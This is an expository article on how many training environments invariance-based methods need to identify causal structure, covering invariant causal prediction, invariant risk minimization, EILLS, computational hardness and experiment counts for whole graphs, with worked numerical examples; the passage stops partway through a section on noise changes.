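# How many training environments it takes for invariance to identify causal structure

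## Environments, interventions and what it means to identify a cause

Causal discovery uses data to work out which variables cause which. Randomised experiments answer this question directly, but they are often too expensive or unethical, and many datasets are observational. An alternative is to compare data from several conditions, such as different countries, years or laboratories. If the relation between two variables stays the same across these conditions, that is evidence that it is causal.

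The economist Trygve Haavelmo realised in 1943 that the relation between causes and their effect stays the same when other parts of the system change, as Bühlmann (2018) recounts in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*. The reverse inference, from stability to cause, got serious attention only in the 2010s. It is harder because a relation can look stable simply when conditions have not varied enough to upset it. Bühlmann concludes that one typically cannot identify the causes without "very many environments" or special assumptions about the functions and the noise. The number needed depends heavily on the problem, and in published proofs it ranges from two environments to a continuum of them.

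### Structural causal models and interventions

A structural causal model describes a system with one equation per variable. Each equation gives its variable as a function of the variable's direct causes, called its parents, and its own noise term. The noise terms are independent of one another. The causal graph has an arrow from each parent to each of its direct effects. It has no cycles, so no variable causes itself, even indirectly.

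The textbook *Elements of Causal Inference* (Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2017) uses a small model in which X causes Y: X := N_X and Y := 4X + N_Y. Both noise terms are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The sign := marks an assignment. The system first produces X and then computes Y from it, so rearranging the second equation to give X in terms of Y would describe a different system.

An intervention changes the equation or noise of one or more variables and leaves the remaining equations as they were. It is hard if it fixes the variable's value and soft if it only alters the variable's distribution. Eberhardt and Scheines, in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, call the two kinds "structural" and "parametric". Their structural example is a drug trial in which a coin flip decides who receives the drug. This removes any influence a patient's age might otherwise have on treatment, so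 the arrow from age to treatment disappears. Their parametric example concerns income, which would be impractical and unethical to assign by coin flip. An experimenter could instead add $10,000 a year to each subject's existing income, which would still depend on education and family background, so the arrows from those variables remain.

In the model above, holding X at 2 gives Y a mean of 8 and a variance of 1. Holding Y at 2 leaves X with its mean of 0 and variance of 1. The textbook compares this to whitening a smoker's teeth, which doesn't change the smoking habit.

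### Why one environment leaves the direction open

Suppose now that a learner sees only passive observations of X and Y. Their joint distribution is Gaussian, and Y has variance 17 (16 from X and 1 from its own noise). A second model with the arrow reversed produces exactly the same distribution. In it, Y is pure noise with variance 17, and X := (4/17)Y plus independent noise of variance 1/17. No amount of observational data can distinguish the two models, because they differ only in their predictions about interventions. If X is held at 2, Y has mean 8 and variance 1 under the first model, but mean 0 and variance 17 under the second.

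The problem extends beyond Gaussian noise. In the textbook, Peters and colleagues prove that every joint distribution of two real-valued variables fits both a model in which X causes Y and a model in which Y causes X. In the first model, the noise N_Y is uniform between 0 and 1, and the equation for Y returns the corresponding quantile of Y given X = x (for a noise value of 0.3, the 30th percentile). This reproduces any conditional distribution of Y given X exactly, and exchanging X and Y gives the second model.

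Restricting the functions can make the causal direction identifiable from a single environment. If the effect is a linear function of the cause plus independent noise, a model of the same form fits in the reverse direction only when the cause and the noise are both Gaussian. Otherwise, one environment is enough to identify the direction. This requires assuming that the linear equation holds and that, when a simple equation fits in only one direction, that direction is the causal one. The textbook gives only informal arguments for the second assumption and describes it as one of the deepest problems in relating probability to causality.

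### Environments and invariance

An environment is a condition under which someone collects data, with its own probability distribution over the same variables. Bühlmann's examples are ten countries, or successive blocks of time in an economic series. In the model, environments usually differ by interventions, but the learner need not know which variables the interventions affected. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) emphasize this in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, since their method requires only that each observation be labelled with its environment.

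Throughout, E is the total number of training environments. Papers on recovering whole graphs often count differently. *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025) and the closely related *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) state their results for two "auxiliary" environments in addition to a base environment, so E = 3.

A set of features is invariant if the relation between those features and the target Y is the same in every environment. Methods differ in how much of that relation must stay the same. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen use a strong version, which requires the whole conditional distribution of Y given the features, including its spread, to be the same. *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (2026) gives conditions under which the parents of Y meet this requirement: the equation for Y is the same in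 every environment, the noise of Y has the same distribution, and that noise is independent of the parents. The distribution of Y given its parents is then the same in every environment. An intervention on Y itself violates the condition on its equation or on its noise, and a hidden variable that affects both Y and one of its parents can violate the independence condition.

The weaker sense concerns only the conditional mean, the average of Y given the features. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) requires the best prediction rule on top of the chosen features to be the same in all environments, and under squared error that rule is the conditional mean. The noise around the mean may still grow or shrink from one environment to the next. *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (2024) also has a condition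 on the mean, that the error averages zero given the parents. When Y takes only two values, the two senses are equivalent because the mean of a yes/no variable fixes its whole distribution. For a continuous target, the conditional mean can stay the same across environments while the rest of the distribution changes greatly.

### A worked example

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of three variables, X₁ → Y → X₂. X₁ is Gaussian noise with variance σ², Y is X₁ plus noise, also with variance σ², and X₂ is Y plus noise with variance 1. The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. The task is to predict Y by least squares using X₁, X₂, both or neither.

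| Features used | Coefficients, σ² = 10 | Coefficients, σ² = 20 | Mean squared error (10; 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | always predict 0 | always predict 0 | 20; 40 |
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 10; 20 |
| X₂ | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.95; 0.98 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.91; 0.95 |

When Y is regressed on X₁ alone, the coefficient is 1 for every σ², because the covariance of X₁ with Y and the variance of X₁ are both σ². When Y is regressed on X₂ alone, the covariance is 2σ² and the variance is 2σ² + 1, so the coefficient approaches 1 as σ² grows. With both features, the coefficients on X₁ and X₂ are 1/(σ² + 1) and σ²/(σ² + 1), which also change with σ².

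X₂ predicts Y with much lower error than X₁ does, so a learner that pools the two environments will put nearly all its weight on X₂. This works until a new environment interferes with X₂. Arjovsky and colleagues consider one that sets X₂ to a million. The two-feature rule fitted in the first environment would then predict a Y of about 909,000, although Y would still be within about ten of zero. The rule based on X₁ alone would predict as well as before.

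Always predicting zero, as in the first row of the table, is also stable because the mean of Y is zero in both environments. Invariance alone therefore does not identify the cause, and a method also needs a rule for choosing among the stable candidates. Invariant risk minimization takes the one that predicts best, which here is X₁. Invariant causal prediction, the method of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, keeps only the features that all stable sets have in common. Applied to the conditional means in this example, that rule would return no features, because the empty set and {X₁} have none in common.

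Under the strong sense of invariance, every set of variables in the example fails. Even the true cause, X₁, fails because the variance of Y given X₁ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Arjovsky and colleagues cite this as a reason to require a weaker form of invariance. Their objection is fair if noise levels differ between environments. Otherwise, the strong sense has the advantage of rejecting more wrong sets.

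What the environments change matters as much as how many there are, as a variation of the example shows. Suppose the noise of Y has variance 10 throughout, and the second environment changes only X₁, raising its variance from 10 to 20. In the strong sense, the empty set now fails because the variance of Y goes from 20 to 30, and X₂ alone fails because its coefficient goes from 0.952 to 0.968. X₁ passes, but so does the pair {X₁, X₂}, whose coefficients are 0.091 and 0.909 in both environments because the mechanisms that generate Y and X₂ have not changed. Adding a third environment, in which the noise of X₂ rises from variance 1 to 5, changes the pair's coefficients to 0.333 and 0.667, so only X₁ still passes. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) has similar synthetic examples, in which two feature sets are invariant with E = 2 and only one is invariant after a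 third environment is added. In the example here, E = 2 would have been enough if the second environment had changed both X₁ and X₂.

*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions on the environments, the parents of Y are the unique minimal invariant set. The result can fail without these conditions. If the second environment had changed only the noise of X₂, Y would have had the same distribution in both environments, and the empty set, which is smaller than {X₁}, would have been invariant.

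### What a count depends on

Whether two environments suffice depends on what the learner is trying to recover. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen seek only the parents of one chosen target. In the two papers on the invariance principle, the goal is to recover every arrow among all the variables. In the main theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues, the learner sees only a scrambled mixture of two unobserved quantities, one with a fixed relation to Y and the other with an unreliable one, and has to extract the first. The motivating case is images, where the causes of a label are objects in the world but the data are pixels. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, seek to recover the graph and its probabilities from the choices of an agent whose regret (its shortfall from the best achievable result) stays small under many shifts.

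The number of environments needed also depends on what may change between them. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen allow almost any intervention that does not change Y's equation or noise. Arjovsky and colleagues also let the noise variance of Y vary within a finite range. *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* keeps every equation in the system fixed and lets only the noise distributions differ. This restriction rules out hard interventions, which replace an equation, and is a large part of why three environments can be enough for a graph of any size.

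The number of environments needed also depends on which functions and noise distributions the theory allows. Linear equations with non-Gaussian noise need only E = 1 to orient a pair of variables, as above, while linear equations with Gaussian noise need more. The 2025 result on whole graphs covers arbitrary invertible nonlinear equations but assumes Gaussian noise, and *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* drops the Gaussian assumption. Changing any one of these settings can change the number, and sometimes no finite number is enough.

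### Environments are not samples

A causal structure is identifiable if it is the only one compatible with the distributions the learner observes and the stated assumptions. This definition assumes that the learner knows those distributions exactly, as it would with unlimited data in each environment. The textbook by Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf describes causal learning as ill-posed on two levels, because a finite sample never determines the distribution and even the complete distribution usually does not determine the causal model. More data helps only with the first problem, so further observations of the Gaussian pair X and Y would not help establish whether X causes Y or Y causes X.

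Most of the theorems count environments and ignore sample size. Eberhardt and Scheines, for instance, count experiments assuming that each one reveals the true independence relations in the population. In practice, both environments and samples are limited. In theory, the difference between the coefficients 0.952 and 0.976 in the table is enough to rule out invariance. By the usual formula for the standard error of a slope, though, it takes roughly 500 observations in each environment for the gap to be twice its standard error. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* therefore adds a margin condition for recovery from samples, which requires the wrong sets to violate invariance by at least some fixed amount.

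*Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) varies the number of environments and the sample size separately in simulations. At a fixed sample size, more environments substantially reduced the error in the coefficients and improved recovery of the true parents. With the number of environments fixed, more observations in each also helped steadily. The simulated data were invariant by construction, which makes this a favorable case. Merging environments leaves fewer of them, with more observations in each. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen point out that this gives the statistical tests more power but can shrink, and never enlarge, the set of causes that the data identify.

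Randomly splitting a dataset in two does not create a second environment either. Both halves follow the same distribution, so every relation that holds in one, including the spurious ones, holds in the other, and E is still 1. Arjovsky and colleagues add that the common practice of shuffling data before training loses real environments, because it erases the record of which examples came from which source. For example, the handwritten digits in the MNIST image collection came from different writers, and careful shuffling mixed them together.

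Splitting data on the value of a variable can produce environments that really differ. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen show that the split is safe if the variable is not a direct or indirect effect of Y, for example because it precedes Y in time. In the chain X₁ → Y → X₂, splitting on whether X₂ is positive is not safe. For the same value of X₁, Y tends to be higher in the environment where X₂ is positive, so the relation between X₁ and Y, the only one that was stable, now differs between environments.

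## Invariant causal prediction: finding the direct causes of one variable

Invariant causal prediction (ICP) is a statistical procedure based on the strong sense of invariance. An analyst picks one target Y and p candidate predictors, and ICP returns the predictors that the data support as parents of Y.

### The procedure

Peters and colleagues mostly use a linear model, in which Y is a weighted sum of its parents plus noise. The weights and the noise distribution are the same in every environment.

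1. List every subset of the p predictors, including the empty set. There are 2^p of them.
2. For each subset, test whether the regression of Y on it has the same coefficients in every environment and leaves residuals (the gaps between Y and its predicted value) with the same distribution. Keep the subset unless the test rejects this at a chosen level α, such as 0.05.
3. Report the predictors that appear in every subset kept.

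Two tests have been proposed for step 2. The first leaves out each environment in turn, fits the regression on the others, predicts Y in the one left out, and checks whether the errors are larger than estimation noise would explain. The second, which is faster, fits one regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of the residuals in each environment with those in the rest.

### Why it rarely names a false cause

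With probability at least 1 − α, every predictor in the output is a parent of Y. The set of true parents is one of the subsets tested, and its hypothesis is true, so a valid test rejects it with probability at most α. If the test doesn't reject it, the intersection of the accepted subsets contains only parents of Y. The 2^p tests need no multiple-testing correction, because only rejecting the set of true parents can put a non-parent in the output.

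The guarantee holds for any number of environments, however similar, but the output may be empty. If all environments are identical, Y has the same distribution in each, so the empty set is accepted and the intersection is empty. This always happens with E = 1. The output is also empty when two accepted subsets have no predictor in common.

The confidence interval for each predictor's coefficient is the union of its intervals across all accepted subsets, with the coefficient set to zero in any subset that omits the predictor. These intervals cover the true coefficients with probability at least 1 − 2α.

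Some violations of the assumptions are fairly harmless. If an environment intervenes on Y itself, typically no subset passes, and with enough data the output is empty. If a hidden variable affects both Y and one of its parents, the output can include a variable that is not a parent. Peters and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and no exact cancellations between causal paths, the output still includes only direct or indirect causes of Y.

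### A worked example with three environments

In the base environment, the earlier chain X₁ → Y → X₂ now has X₁ := N₁, Y := X₁ + N_Y and X₂ := Y + N₂, with every noise variance equal to 1. Environment B raises the variance of N₂ from 1 to 4 and changes nothing else. Environment C leaves N₂ at variance 1 and moves the mean of X₁ from 0 to 3. The table gives the best linear prediction of Y from each subset, with the residual variance in brackets.

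| Subset | Base | B: noisier X₂ | C: X₁ shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 (2) | 0 (2) | 3 (2) |
| X₁ | X₁ (1) | X₁ (1) | X₁ (1) |
| X₂ | 0.667X₂ (0.667) | 0.333X₂ (1.333) | 1 + 0.667X₂ (0.667) |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂ (0.5) | 0.8X₁ + 0.2X₂ (0.8) | 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂ (0.5) |

In the base environment, X₁ and X₂ are equally informative about Y, since each differs from it by noise of variance 1. In B, X₂ differs from Y by more noise, so the best prediction puts more weight on X₁.

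With only the base environment and B, both subsets that contain X₂ fail the invariance test. The empty set and {X₁} pass, and their intersection is empty, so the procedure identifies no direct causes.

This caution is justified because a different model, in which Y has no parents, produces exactly the same distributions as the chain in the base environment and in B. In that model, Y is noise with variance 2, X₁ := 0.5Y plus noise of variance 0.5, and X₂ := Y + N₂. No method could therefore tell from these two environments alone whether X₁ is a cause of Y or an effect of it.

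Environment C changes X₁, which changes Y, so the empty set now fails. {X₁} is the only subset that passes in all three environments, so it is the output. A single environment that combined the two changes would have given the same output with E = 2.

Environment C alone would also have been enough. Between the base environment and C, {X₁} and {X₁, X₂} both pass, and their intersection is {X₁}. The useful environment for this procedure is the one that changes the parent, X₁, because changing X₂ only removes subsets that the intersection would have cut down anyway.

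### What the identifiability theorem requires

The main identifiability theorem of Peters and colleagues gives conditions under which the output, with unlimited data, is exactly the set of parents of Y. It assumes a linear, acyclic model with Gaussian noise in which every variable is observed. It also assumes that one environment is purely observational and that no environment changes the equation or noise of Y. Under these assumptions, any one of the three regimes below is sufficient. The counts of E include the observational environment.

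| How the other environments differ | Exact condition | E |
|---|---|---|
| Hard interventions on one predictor at a time | Every predictor has an environment that fixes it alone, at a value different from its observational mean | p + 1 |
| Noise interventions on one predictor at a time | Every predictor has an environment that changes its noise alone, either multiplying it by a factor A, with E[A²] finite and not equal to 1, or adding an independent term C with nonzero mean or finite nonzero variance | p + 1 |
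| Noise interventions on all predictors at once | One environment multiplies each predictor's noise by its own independent random factor, which has a probability density and a finite second moment, or adds a random shift to it; the linear coefficients of the predictors may change too | 2 |

The three environments of the worked example satisfy the second row, with p = 2 and E = 3.

The argument for separate interventions explains where p + 1 comes from. Suppose a subset that omits a parent passes the test. Its residual is then the noise of Y plus some leftover combination of predictors. At least one predictor in that combination has no directed path to any of the others. Intervening on this predictor alone changes only its own contribution to the residual, so the distribution of the residual changes and the subset fails after all. Which predictor this is depends on the subset and on the unknown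 graph, but intervening on each predictor in turn covers every case.

The conditions on the size of the interventions matter too. Peters and colleagues give a counterexample in which Y := X₂ + X₃ + N_Y and X₃ := −X₂ + N₃, where N₃ has the same distribution as X₂. In the observational environment the X₂ terms cancel, leaving Y = N₃ + N_Y. Fixing X₂ at 0, its mean, gives the same expression. Fixing X₃ at 0 gives Y = X₂ + N_Y, which has the same distribution as N₃ + N_Y. The distribution of Y is therefore the same in all three environments, so the output is empty even though each predictor has been intervened on separately.

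When all the noises change at once, the theorem's guarantee depends on the scaling factors being random. Suppose Y has two independent parents with coefficients of 1, and the second environment changes their variances from 1 and 2 to 2 and 1. With unit noise, Y has variance 4 in both environments, so the empty set passes and neither parent is identified. If each observation's noise is instead multiplied by a freshly drawn random factor, the noise is no longer Gaussian, and the proof uses this to show that no such cancellation can hide the change. The theorem's two-environment result therefore does not cover a fixed rise in variance from 1 to 4, as in environment B. Such a change may still be enough in a particular model, as it is in the combined environment of the example, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

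Each of the three regimes is sufficient but not necessary. In a second theorem, Peters and colleagues show that intervening on a single variable can be enough, so two environments (E = 2) can suffice for any number of predictors. The variable must be the "youngest" parent of Y, meaning that it has no directed path to any other parent, and every other parent must have an arrow into it. The model's coefficients and variances must also be generic, meaning that the theorem holds with probability one if they are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. In the paper's example, Y has parents X₂ and X₃, and the second environment intervenes on X₃. Only {X₂, X₃} and {X₂, X₃, X₄} pass, so their intersection gives both parents.

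Two environments can also be enough when hidden variables affect both Y and its parents. In that setting, Peters and colleagues require only that the residuals have the same distribution across environments, not that they also be independent of the predictors. Only the true coefficients meet this requirement if the second environment adds independent random variation to the predictors with a full-rank covariance matrix, so that they vary in every direction. However, ordinary regression no longer finds the candidate coefficients, and the computation needed for a direct grid search grows exponentially with the number of predictors.

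### Two environments in simulations and real data

Peters and colleagues used two environments (E = 2) throughout. In their simulations, they generated 1,000 datasets from each of 100 settings of random linear Gaussian models, with one observational and one interventional environment. Invariant causal prediction kept the rate of false selections below the intended 5%, while every competing method had a rate of 40% or more in some settings.

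Invariant causal prediction did less well at recovering the exact set of parents, and was the best method in 23 of the 100 settings. LiNGAM, which exploits non-Gaussian noise, was best in 54, even though its theory doesn't cover interventional data. A graph search that was given the intervention targets was best in 14. Invariant causal prediction kept its error rate low in these simulations by leaving out variables when the evidence was unclear, which meant it often missed parents.

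The main real dataset measured the activity of 6,170 yeast genes in 160 ordinary samples and 1,479 strains, each with one gene deleted. Peters and colleagues pooled the deletions into one interventional environment, holding out a third of them at a time to check the predictions. Treating each deletion as its own environment would have been closer to the theorem's one-at-a-time regimes, but each environment would have contained only one observation. For each target gene, the researchers used a standard prediction method to shortlist ten candidate causes, then tested the 176 subsets of at most three.

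The procedure produced eight gene pairs that the held-out deletions could check. Six were correct, meaning that deleting the supposed cause pushed the target gene's activity into the extreme 1% of its normal range on either side. Random guessing would have been right 9.2% of the time, and the top eight pairs from each competing method included one or two correct ones. The sample is tiny, though, and the result depended on the settings, since the same method got 9 of 21 right with a looser threshold for model fit. The check also counts indirect effects as successes, so it does not test whether the procedure found direct causes.

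A second application concerned 4,739 American school pupils and whether they earned a bachelor's degree. Peters and colleagues made two environments by splitting the pupils by distance to the nearest four-year college, at 10 miles. The split is legitimate because the distance precedes the degree. Of the 8,192 possible subsets of predictors, 1,565 passed the invariance test, so these two environments left much of the causal structure undetermined. Only two predictors had 90% confidence intervals that excluded zero, the pupil's test score and whether the father lacked a college degree.

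### Which subsets are invariant

*What Environment Invariance Identifies*, a 2026 preprint by Ridham Patel, proves that under two conditions the invariant subsets are exactly those that contain all the parents of Y and none of its descendants (its direct or indirect effects). The parents are therefore the smallest invariant set, but not the only one. If the chain had an extra variable Z that caused X₁, the set {X₁, Z} would also be invariant, however many environments there were, because Z carries no information about Y once X₁ is known.

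The preprint separates the two conditions because they can fail independently:

- *Parent activation*: every subset that omits a parent must fail in some pair of environments. It is enough that, for each parent, some environment shifts that parent's distribution given the others, and that the shift does not cancel out in Y.
- *Descendant activation*: every subset that contains a descendant must fail in some pair of environments. It is enough that, for each descendant, some environment intervenes on a mechanism along a path from Y to it.

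Environment B activates the descendant X₂ and environment C activates the parent X₁. Parent activation alone is enough for invariant causal prediction to return exactly the parents. Every subset that passes then contains all the parents, and the set of parents itself passes, so the intersection of the passing subsets is the set of parents.

Patel assumes these conditions rather than deriving them from a number of environments, so the theorem sets no minimum beyond E = 2. A single extra environment could meet both conditions if it altered every mechanism except Y's and no cancellation occurred. The preprint also shows how cancellation can arise in an ordinary nonlinear model. If Y's response to its causes levels off, a large shift in one parent can push Y into the flat region, where shifts in the other parents have no effect.

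Environments can also be too different. Without a linear model, a test can compare the distribution of Y given X₁ only at values of X₁ that occur in both environments. If X₁ lies near 0 in one environment and near 1,000 in the other, there is nothing to compare. A linear model allows a comparison by making the strong assumption that the same line holds across the gap.

In Patel's simulations with eight predictors and 1,000 observations, the results matched every prediction of the theory, including that supersets of the parents are accepted. But two natural designs for a statistical test without a linear model rejected truly invariant sets 49.3% and 100% of the time, against an intended 5%, and the design Patel adopted also rejected them somewhat too often. This undermines the guarantee of Peters and colleagues in nonlinear settings, because their proof needs a test that rarely rejects the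 true parents.

Zhang, Shen and Zhang (2026), in *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression*, also a preprint, give conditions that an analyst could calculate from a known model. They assume Gaussian noise and linear equations, with parents that are independent of one another. In environment e, each parent j has mean μ_j and variance σ_j², and its coefficient β_j in the equation for Y never changes. Each non-parent responds to Y with a coefficient α_j and has its own noise variance s_j², both of which may vary with e. The set of parents is identifiable if every wrong subset meets the condition that applies to it:

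- If the subset only omits parents, the sum of β_jμ_j or the sum of β_j²σ_j² over the omitted parents must differ between some two environments.
- If it only adds non-parents, the sum of α_j²/s_j² over the added variables must differ between some two environments.
- If it does both, the added variables must not compensate exactly for the omitted parents in every environment.

In the worked example, environment B changes α²/s² for X₂ from 1 to 0.25, so adding X₂ to X₁ produces a detectable change. Environment B leaves both sums for X₁ unchanged, but environment C changes βμ for X₁ from 0 to 3. The two-parent example with swapped variances violates the condition on omissions because swapping them leaves their sum unchanged (1 + 2 = 2 + 1).

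The conditions cover omitting a single parent and adding a single non-parent, so every predictor has to change in some way in at least one environment. The predictors can all change in the same environment, and a typical second environment that altered everything except the equation of Y would satisfy all the conditions. These conditions are sufficient to single out one set, which is more than the intersection rule needs.

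Zhang and colleagues build on this with an estimation method that assigns each predictor one of two roles. The predictor either has one coefficient in the equation for Y, shared by all environments, or depends on Y through a separate coefficient in each environment. Treating a predictor as an effect of Y therefore takes E parameters, one per environment, instead of a single shared one. When some predictors have no relation to Y, the method yields a class of supersets of Y's parents, and a further selection step recovers the smallest.

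### Choosing the best predictor among the stable sets

Returning the intersection means that one uninformative subset, usually the empty one, can wipe out the whole answer. Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, look for the stable set that predicts best instead. Their method, called EILLS, chooses coefficients β to minimise

Σ_e E[(Y − βᵀX)²] + γ Σ_j 1{β_j ≠ 0} Σ_e (E[(Y − βᵀX)X_j])²,

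where e runs over environments, j over predictors, and E[·] is the average within environment e. The first sum is the total prediction error. The second penalises any predictor in use that still correlates with the residuals in some environment. It is zero only when the same coefficients are the best linear fit, on the chosen predictors, in every environment. Like invariant risk minimization, this is a condition on prediction rules and ignores the spread of the noise.

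A variable is spurious if it correlates, on average across environments, with the part of Y that Y's parents do not explain. The identification condition is that every subset of predictors containing a spurious variable has different regression coefficients in at least two environments. If this condition holds and γ is large enough, the true coefficients are the unique minimiser. Two environments can satisfy the condition for any number of predictors.

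The condition holds for the base environment and B, because the coefficients shift for both subsets containing X₂. EILLS returns X₁ with coefficient 1, where invariant causal prediction returns nothing. For the base environment and C, invariant causal prediction returns {X₁}, but EILLS would also include X₂, an effect of Y, because the pair {X₁, X₂} keeps its coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5 and predicts better than X₁ alone. Neither method's condition implies the other, since EILLS relies on changes to the effects of Y and the intersection rule relies on changes to the causes of Y. The worked example therefore does not support, as a general claim, Fan and colleagues' conclusion that EILLS needs a weaker condition, and so fewer environments, than invariant causal prediction.

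EILLS also relies more on untestable assumptions, because an analyst cannot tell from the data whether its identification condition holds. In the alternative model where Y causes both X₁ and X₂, the base environment and B look the same as before, so EILLS would again select X₁, this time wrongly. The condition fails in that model because X₁ is spurious and its coefficient does not change between environments.

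Fan and colleagues give a case in which two clearly different environments are not enough. They use the same chain with Y of variance 1, half of it from X₁, and X₂ := sY plus noise of variance 1, where the strength s differs between environments. The coefficient of Y on X₂ alone is s/(s² + 1), which is 0.4 both for s = 2 and for s = 0.5. The coefficients also match for any other two strengths whose product is 1. The subset {X₂} then looks as stable as {X₁}, and in this example both have an average prediction error of 0.5. Invariance in the strong sense would distinguish them, because the residual variance with X₂ is 0.2 in one environment and 0.8 in the other.

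The method also needs more data when the environments are more alike. Fan and colleagues illustrate this with the task of telling cows from camels in photographs, where the background often matches the animal. If it matches 90% of the time in one environment and 60% in the other, they expect a moderate γ to be enough. With 90% and 89%, both γ and the dataset must be far larger. In well-behaved cases the error in the coefficients is of order √(p/(nE)) + p/n, where n is the number of observations per environment. Adding environments shrinks only the first term, so many small environments cannot fully replace a few large ones.

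### Why finding a stable set is computationally hard

Both invariant causal prediction and the exact version of EILLS search through subsets of the predictors, and the number of subsets doubles with each added predictor. The 13 predictors in the education data gave 8,192 subsets, while 40 predictors would give about a trillion. If Y has at most s parents, invariant causal prediction needs to test only subsets of up to s predictors, and with p predictors the work grows roughly as p^s.

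In the preprint *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a cleverer algorithm could avoid the search. They reduced the task to deciding whether some non-empty subset of predictors has the same nonzero regression coefficients in two environments. The input is the exact covariance matrix of the predictors in each environment and their exact covariances with Y, so there is no sampling error.

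Checking whether one subset is invariant is quick, since it takes two small matrix inversions. But Gu and colleagues prove that deciding whether any invariant subset exists is NP-hard. A fast algorithm for this problem would give fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. The proof uses 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula made of three-part clauses. It turns each formula into a pair of environments that has an invariant subset exactly when the formula can be satisfied.

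The problem remains NP-hard even when the identification condition of Fan and colleagues holds. Two environments can therefore be enough to determine the answer even when there is no practical way to compute it. Adding environments does not remove the worst case, because a third environment may have the same distribution as the second.

Ordinary variable selection has a similar difficulty, but a convex approximation such as the lasso still predicts well there under mild conditions. For invariance problems, however, Gu and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a reasonable estimation error in every case, unless P = NP. This result concerns the hardest cases and does not establish how often real datasets resemble them. The heuristic searches in this literature often work well in simulations.

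Their own method can run faster under extra assumptions. It minimises the pooled prediction error plus a penalty on the size of each coefficient, with a heavier penalty for predictors whose inclusion makes the fit vary more between environments. A tuning parameter moves the solution smoothly from the best pooled prediction to the causal coefficients. With little computation, the method recovers the causal coefficients only if the relations among the variables have a suitable low-dimensional structure. With the full exponential computation, it needs the same assumptions as EILLS.

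## Recovering the whole causal graph: from one experiment per variable to two extra environments

Invariant causal prediction searches for the parents of one target variable. To recover the whole graph, a learner has to determine, for every pair of variables, whether an arrow joins them and which way it points. With 1,000 variables there are 499,500 pairs, and published bounds on the number of environments needed range from 999 down to three. Most of the difference comes from how much each environment changes.

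### Experiments that a researcher designs

When a researcher chooses which variables to randomise, each experiment is an environment with known hard interventions. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2004), in *N−1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables*, proved that N − 1 experiments are enough to recover the causal graph over N > 2 variables when each experiment randomises one variable. In the worst case, no strategy can do it with fewer such experiments, even if it picks each one after seeing the earlier results.

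The proof assumes no hidden common causes, no feedback loops and no selection bias (where the variables under study affect which cases enter the sample). It also assumes the researcher knows exactly which variables are independent of which others in each experiment, and that these independences match the graph, which rules out influences that cancel exactly. The functions and the noise distributions can be almost anything.

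What an experiment reveals about a pair of variables V and W depends on which of them it randomises:

- If it randomises V and leaves W alone, it shows whether V is a direct cause of W. It cannot show whether W causes V, because randomising V cuts every arrow into V.
- If it leaves both alone, it shows whether an arrow joins them but often not its direction.
- If it randomises both, it shows nothing about the pair.

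Settling a pair therefore takes two informative experiments. One must randomise exactly one of the two variables. The second can randomise only the other variable, or neither. If a researcher randomises every variable except one, each in its own experiment, these experiments test any two of the randomised variables in both directions. For a pair that includes the remaining variable, any experiment on a third variable provides the second test, so the result requires N > 2.

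*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2005) shows that if each experiment can randomise any number of variables independently, ⌊log₂ N⌋ + 1 experiments are enough, and in the worst case necessary, to identify the causal graph over N variables, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For N = 1,000, this gives 10 experiments, compared with 999 when each experiment randomises only one variable.

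To see why, suppose the variables are labelled 0 to 999 and each label is written with ten binary digits. The first experiment randomises the variables whose first digit is 1, the second randomises those whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two labels differ in some digit, so some experiment randomises exactly one of the two variables. Any experiment that does not randomise that same variable provides the pair's other test. Such an experiment exists unless the variable's label is ten ones, which is 1,023 and so not in use. With 1,024 variables, one would be randomised every time, and no experiment could reveal an arrow into it. The researcher would then need an eleventh experiment, in which nothing is randomised.

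The worst case is a graph in which an arrow joins every pair of variables, because the independences then give no information about direction. In sparser graphs, they often determine some directions without experiments. If V₁ and V₂ both cause V₃ and no arrow joins V₁ to V₂, the two are independent but become dependent when we condition on V₃, and this pattern determines the direction of both arrows.

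Limiting how many variables each experiment can randomise raises the number of experiments needed. If the limit is 125 out of 1,000 variables, 35 experiments are enough. The researcher divides the variables into eight blocks of 125 and randomises seven of the blocks, one per experiment, which leaves only the pairs within each block to settle. Seven more experiments can settle one block, because 2⁷ = 128 exceeds 125. Each of these randomises only about half the block, so two blocks can share an experiment. The eight blocks therefore take four rounds of seven, or 28 experiments, in addition to the first seven.

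Independently randomising hundreds of variables in one experiment is rarely possible. The closest case Eberhardt and colleagues mention is suppressing several genes at once, which they note is not randomisation. Most environments are not designed. A different year or laboratory typically changes the amount of noise and leaves the equations the same, or nearly the same.

### Two variables and a change in the noise

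Suppose X₁ := S₁ and X₂ := X₁ + S₂, where S₁ and S₂ are independent Gaussian noise terms with mean 0 and variance 1. As with the earlier Gaussian pair, a reversed model, in which X₁ := ½X₂ plus noise of variance ½, fits a single environment equally well.

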